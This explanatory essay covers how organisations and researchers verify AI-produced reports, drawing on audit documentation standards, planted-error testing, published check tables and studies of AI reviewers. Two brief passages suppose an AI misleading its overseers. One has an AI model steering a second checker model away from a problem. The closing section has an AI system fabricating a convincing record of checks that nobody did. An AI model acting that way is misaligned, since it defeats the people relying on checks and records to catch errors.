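The Florida lawyer who said he had checked his citations but edited and filed the wrong draft needed a way to tell the two files apart. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file, would have worked, because changing even one comma produces a different code. The manager can write down the code for the version she approves, and whoever sends the report can check that its code matches. If someone edits the report after she approves it, she has to review the changes and approve the new version.

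Fixing a version is especially important for work that keeps changing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a review of research on how people and AI work together. AI agents update the review as new studies appear. The figures on its website will change, but every count in the paper refers to the data of 26 October 2026, so readers can tell which version the researchers stand behind.

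The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to reject the report. Before assigning the review, the firm can estimate the time needed by multiplying the number of statements by the minutes it takes to check each one, then either allow that time or accept a partial check. The approval form should let the manager approve the report, approve it with listed exceptions, or reject it.

Rejecting a statement should also be easy for the manager, who should be able to leave the correction to someone else, as Beck and colleagues suggest. If someone more senior overrules her, that person should have to write down why. AS 1215 similarly requires auditors to document disagreements within the team and how they resolved them. The case for these rules comes mostly from law and professional practice, and there is little experimental evidence that they help reviewers find more errors.

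### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The share of statements that reviewers approve can be a very misleading measure of whether a firm's reviews work. A perfect reviewer of the depot report would approve 37 of the 40 statements, or 92.5%. Someone who rejected three statements at random would have the same approval rate, but a 79% chance of missing all three errors.

Time spent is slightly more useful because it can show that a review was too short. Cigna's doctors could not have read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But a long review proves little, since the manager may have left the document open during lunch or spent two hours correcting its style.

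Planted errors measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes. Someone other than the reviewer alters a few statements in a copy of a real report and keeps a list of the changes. The firm then counts how many the reviewer finds. Airport security tests screeners the same way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The results can also help estimate how many real errors remain. If the manager finds six of ten planted errors, she probably finds about 60% of similar real ones. If she also finds three real errors, the best estimate is that the report had five (3 ÷ 0.6) and two remain. This estimate is rough, because with ten planted errors her true detection rate could be from about 26% to 88%. A firm would get a much better estimate by combining results from many reviews.

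The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If they are all swapped digits, the manager may score well and still miss a changed definition or a missing warning. The firm should tell reviewers that it sometimes plants errors, and it should plant them in a separate copy so that none reach a client.

The same principle works for AI checkers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs of criticisms made the same point. The study first tested the model on 164 pairs that people had labelled. The model recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and wrongly classified 3.2% of the others as similar. The study then used these error rates to correct its results. For example, if the model classified 10% of pairs as similar, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032), or about 8%.

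There is less evidence on planted errors in everyday reviews. Researchers have used them to show that doctors miss mistakes in AI-drafted messages, but this doesn't show that regular tests with planted errors make doctors more careful. Hashimoto and Tomai planned to test their AI-led checks against 60 items with known answers but had not done so when they submitted their paper.

### What a review record needs

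Auditors have detailed rules for showing that a check took place. Under AS 1215, whose latest version takes effect on 15 December 2026, their files must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The files must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

ISA 230, the international standard, has a very similar test. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), also says auditors must record the extent of each review, which a name and date don't show.

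Several of the other audit rules would suit AI-produced work:

- Auditors identify the specific items they tested, so someone else can find them.
- They keep significant information that contradicts their conclusions and record how they dealt with it.
- They can't rely on a spoken explanation alone to show that they did the work.
- After they close the file, they can add to it but can't delete anything. In the US, each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

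According to the SEC, American auditors now have 14 days after releasing their report to complete the file, down from 45. The Irish standard says notes made after the work tend to be less accurate than notes made during it, so the manager should fill in her record as she works.

Her record for the depot report could fit on a page:

| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Version checked | Depot report, version 7, hash beginning 9f3c |
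| Prepared by | The firm's AI system, from documents chosen by A. Lind, analyst |
| Checked by | J. Marsh, manager, 2 December 2026, 14:00 to 17:00 |
| Checked because the recommendation depends on them | Statements 2, 5, 7, 11, 16, 23, 31 and 38, each compared with the page it cites |
| Checked at random | Statements 1, 9, 12, 14, 20, 22, 27, 30, 33 and 40, each compared with the page it cites; no errors found |
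| Recalculated | Repair cost per bus: 2.1 million ÷ 150 = 14,000 |
| Error found | Statement 7 had a repair bill of 1.2 million; the 2024 accounts, page 31, have 2.1 million |
| Unresolved doubt | Statement 16 compares repair costs with other cities, but our accounts count new tyres as repairs and theirs may not |
| Not checked | The other 22 statements; whether the folder contains warnings that the report leaves out |
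| Decision | Version 8, hash beginning 41be, approved with the doubt and the unchecked items above; the only change from version 7 is the repair bill |

A consultant who knows transport accounts but has never seen the project could repeat any of these checks. The director can see that nobody has checked for missing warnings and can request that check before the city buys land.

A report can have a record of its checks and still contain errors. In this example, the manager found one of the three errors, and the other two are among the 22 statements she didn't check. She found no errors in her random sample of ten, but at 95% confidence there could still be up to seven among those 22. The record tells the director which statements the manager didn't check, so the director can have someone check any that become important.

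### Research papers that disclose their checks

Some researchers who use AI now publish similar records. Hashimoto and Tomai used AI for much of their checking as well as for the original analyses, and their supplement has a table of what they verified themselves. These are some of its entries:

| Step | What the two researchers checked |
|---|---|
| Running the AI agents | Monitored the runs and read part of the records |
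| AI answers to five test questions | Read one answer |
| An AI check of those answers against the records | Read only a summary |
| An AI audit of 30 random statements | Read the statements and verdicts, but did not compare them with the records |
| Preparing the supplementary data | Blank, meaning not verified |
| Writing the paper and supplement | Read both in full |

They also list four things that nobody checked, including whether the values in the database match the papers they came from. A reader who saw only the usual promise to take responsibility for the paper would not know about these gaps.

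The audit covered 30 of the 1,474 statements in the agents' knowledge bases. The AI judged 12 consistent with the records, 15 partly consistent and 2 inconsistent, while 1 had no numbers to check. Most of the partly consistent statements had the right numbers but added an unsupported generalisation, such as "stable across all cycles". Readers therefore have more reason to doubt the sweeping claims than the figures.

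The researchers' declarations are unusually candid, but they fall short of the audit standard. The researchers made them all on 22 October 2026, although the main experiments had ended in April. For some of the code, they say they read part of it but don't say which files, so an outsider couldn't repeat the check.

Vaccaro and colleagues instead audited samples of their AI agents' work. The agents screened 15,495 records, selected 420 papers, and extracted 1,955 results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages: screening abstracts, reading full papers, and extracting results. They describe this as "a sanity check" because the samples were small and they did the checking themselves.

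They also had a model from a different company check another 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The disagreements about full papers were cases where the second model couldn't access the text, so the two would probably agree more than 83% of the time on papers they had both read. At the extraction stage, the second model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

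Even if the second model never misses an error, finding none in 30 papers leaves it possible that about 38 of the 420 contain one. The sample is even weaker evidence about studies that the agents wrongly excluded. The agents rejected about 13,000 records based on their abstracts. If 1% of those rejections were mistakes, the review would have lost about 130 potentially relevant papers, and a sample of 30 would probably include none of them. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger, independent audits.

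### How far AI can help with checking

AI checkers are most useful for work that people skip because it takes too long. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists assess 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* or its sister journals. Unlike most human reviewers, the AI reviewers routinely opened the code submitted with the papers. In one physics paper, reading the code helped reveal that the text and the algorithm seemed to describe different calculations. The scientist assessing that review was impressed and said that reading code takes so much time that "I am not doing it on a regular basis".

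About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82% of these were correct. This is a large benefit for a check that needs little human time. The models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

But the AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer of each paper. Scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best human reviewers. A common mistake was to complain that something was missing when it was in the paper. The AI reviewers also applied general standards where a field had its own. One asked for details that would let outsiders reproduce a particle physics result from CERN, which normally keeps such details internal.

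A reviewer can easily handle the first kind of mistake by opening the page, but she needs to know the field to recognise the second. An AI checker's objections are therefore a good list of places to look, but she should confirm each one before changing the report.

A second AI checker can find errors that the first one missed. In the thermoelectric study, a Claude model traced one of the answers back to the records without noticing the unconverted values. A model from OpenAI then traced the same answer without seeing Claude's results and found the error.

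A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of the possible pairings of their criticisms, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. This suggests that AI checkers may share blind spots, although the researchers measured what the reviewers raised, not what they missed. Each AI reviewer was also limited to five criticisms, so they may have overlapped partly because they all concentrated on the most obvious problems.

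Using models from different companies is a sensible precaution, but Hashimoto and Tomai note a remaining weakness in their own study. Claude wrote the OpenAI model's instructions and chose its background material, so it could have steered the second model away from a problem. A person should decide what the second model looks at, or at least give it the original sources.

AutoAnalysis found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This last result is exploratory, and the studies covered much more than reviewing, but it suggests having an AI system compare all 40 statements with their sources while the manager concentrates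 on definitions, missing evidence and whether the recommendation follows.

A reviewer who relies on AI would still be accountable for the result. In audits, for example, the firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for quality when they use AI, according to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator.

### Whether checking uses up the time that AI saved

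Lahlou and colleagues found that AI saved less time than one might expect. The researchers needed the expertise that comes from reading the literature to notice what was wrong with an AI-written review, and reading the literature was the work they had hoped to avoid. The depot manager has a milder version of this problem, because she needs to understand bus maintenance accounts to check a report that was supposed to save her from studying them.

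Whether AI still saves time depends on how long the work would have taken without it. A full check of the depot report takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. The firm still saves a lot of time if writing the report without AI would have taken two weeks, but most of the saving is gone if it would have taken a day, and the person writing it would have learned more about the subject. If better links cut each check from ten minutes to four, the manager could check all 40 statements in 2 hours and 40 minutes, which is within the time she already has.

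She could also ask for a shorter report. An AI system can add 20 statements in seconds, but a person takes ten minutes to check each one. If a statement isn't worth ten minutes of checking, it probably doesn't belong in the report.

Some work is too large to check in full. The main experiment in the thermoelectric study, for example, left 4,632 files. Reviewers of such work must either check a sample or check nothing, so the argument about lost time has less force. For audits, the FRC treats human review as one of four kinds of safeguard, along with the design of the system, its certification, and staff education and governance. It leaves the amount of each to professional judgement. A firm that has tested its AI system thoroughly on similar reports can reasonably check fewer statements than a firm that has just installed it.

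### Whether the record becomes a ritual

People who fill in the same form repeatedly may stop thinking about it. A manager could copy the previous record, change the date and tick every box. Auditors have long known about this problem. In explaining its documentation rules, the PCAOB warns that auditors who initial the steps in their work plan should also have proper documentation to support those initials.

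The best protection against superficial checks is to ask for details that are hard to supply without doing the work. Instead of a "sources checked" box, which takes a second to tick, the review form can ask for the page number and the figure found there, such as page 31 and 2.1 million. The reviewer has to find the page to fill this in, and a colleague can confirm the entry in a minute. The form should also be short, since even for auditors, IAASA considers it neither necessary nor practicable to document everything they considered.

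AI makes it easier to produce records of checks that nobody did. A system that can write the depot report can also write a convincing account of how somebody checked it, with page numbers and a plausible doubt about tyres, so a detailed record doesn't prove that anyone did the check. Somebody has to periodically pick a few entries at random, open the sources and see whether the record is true.
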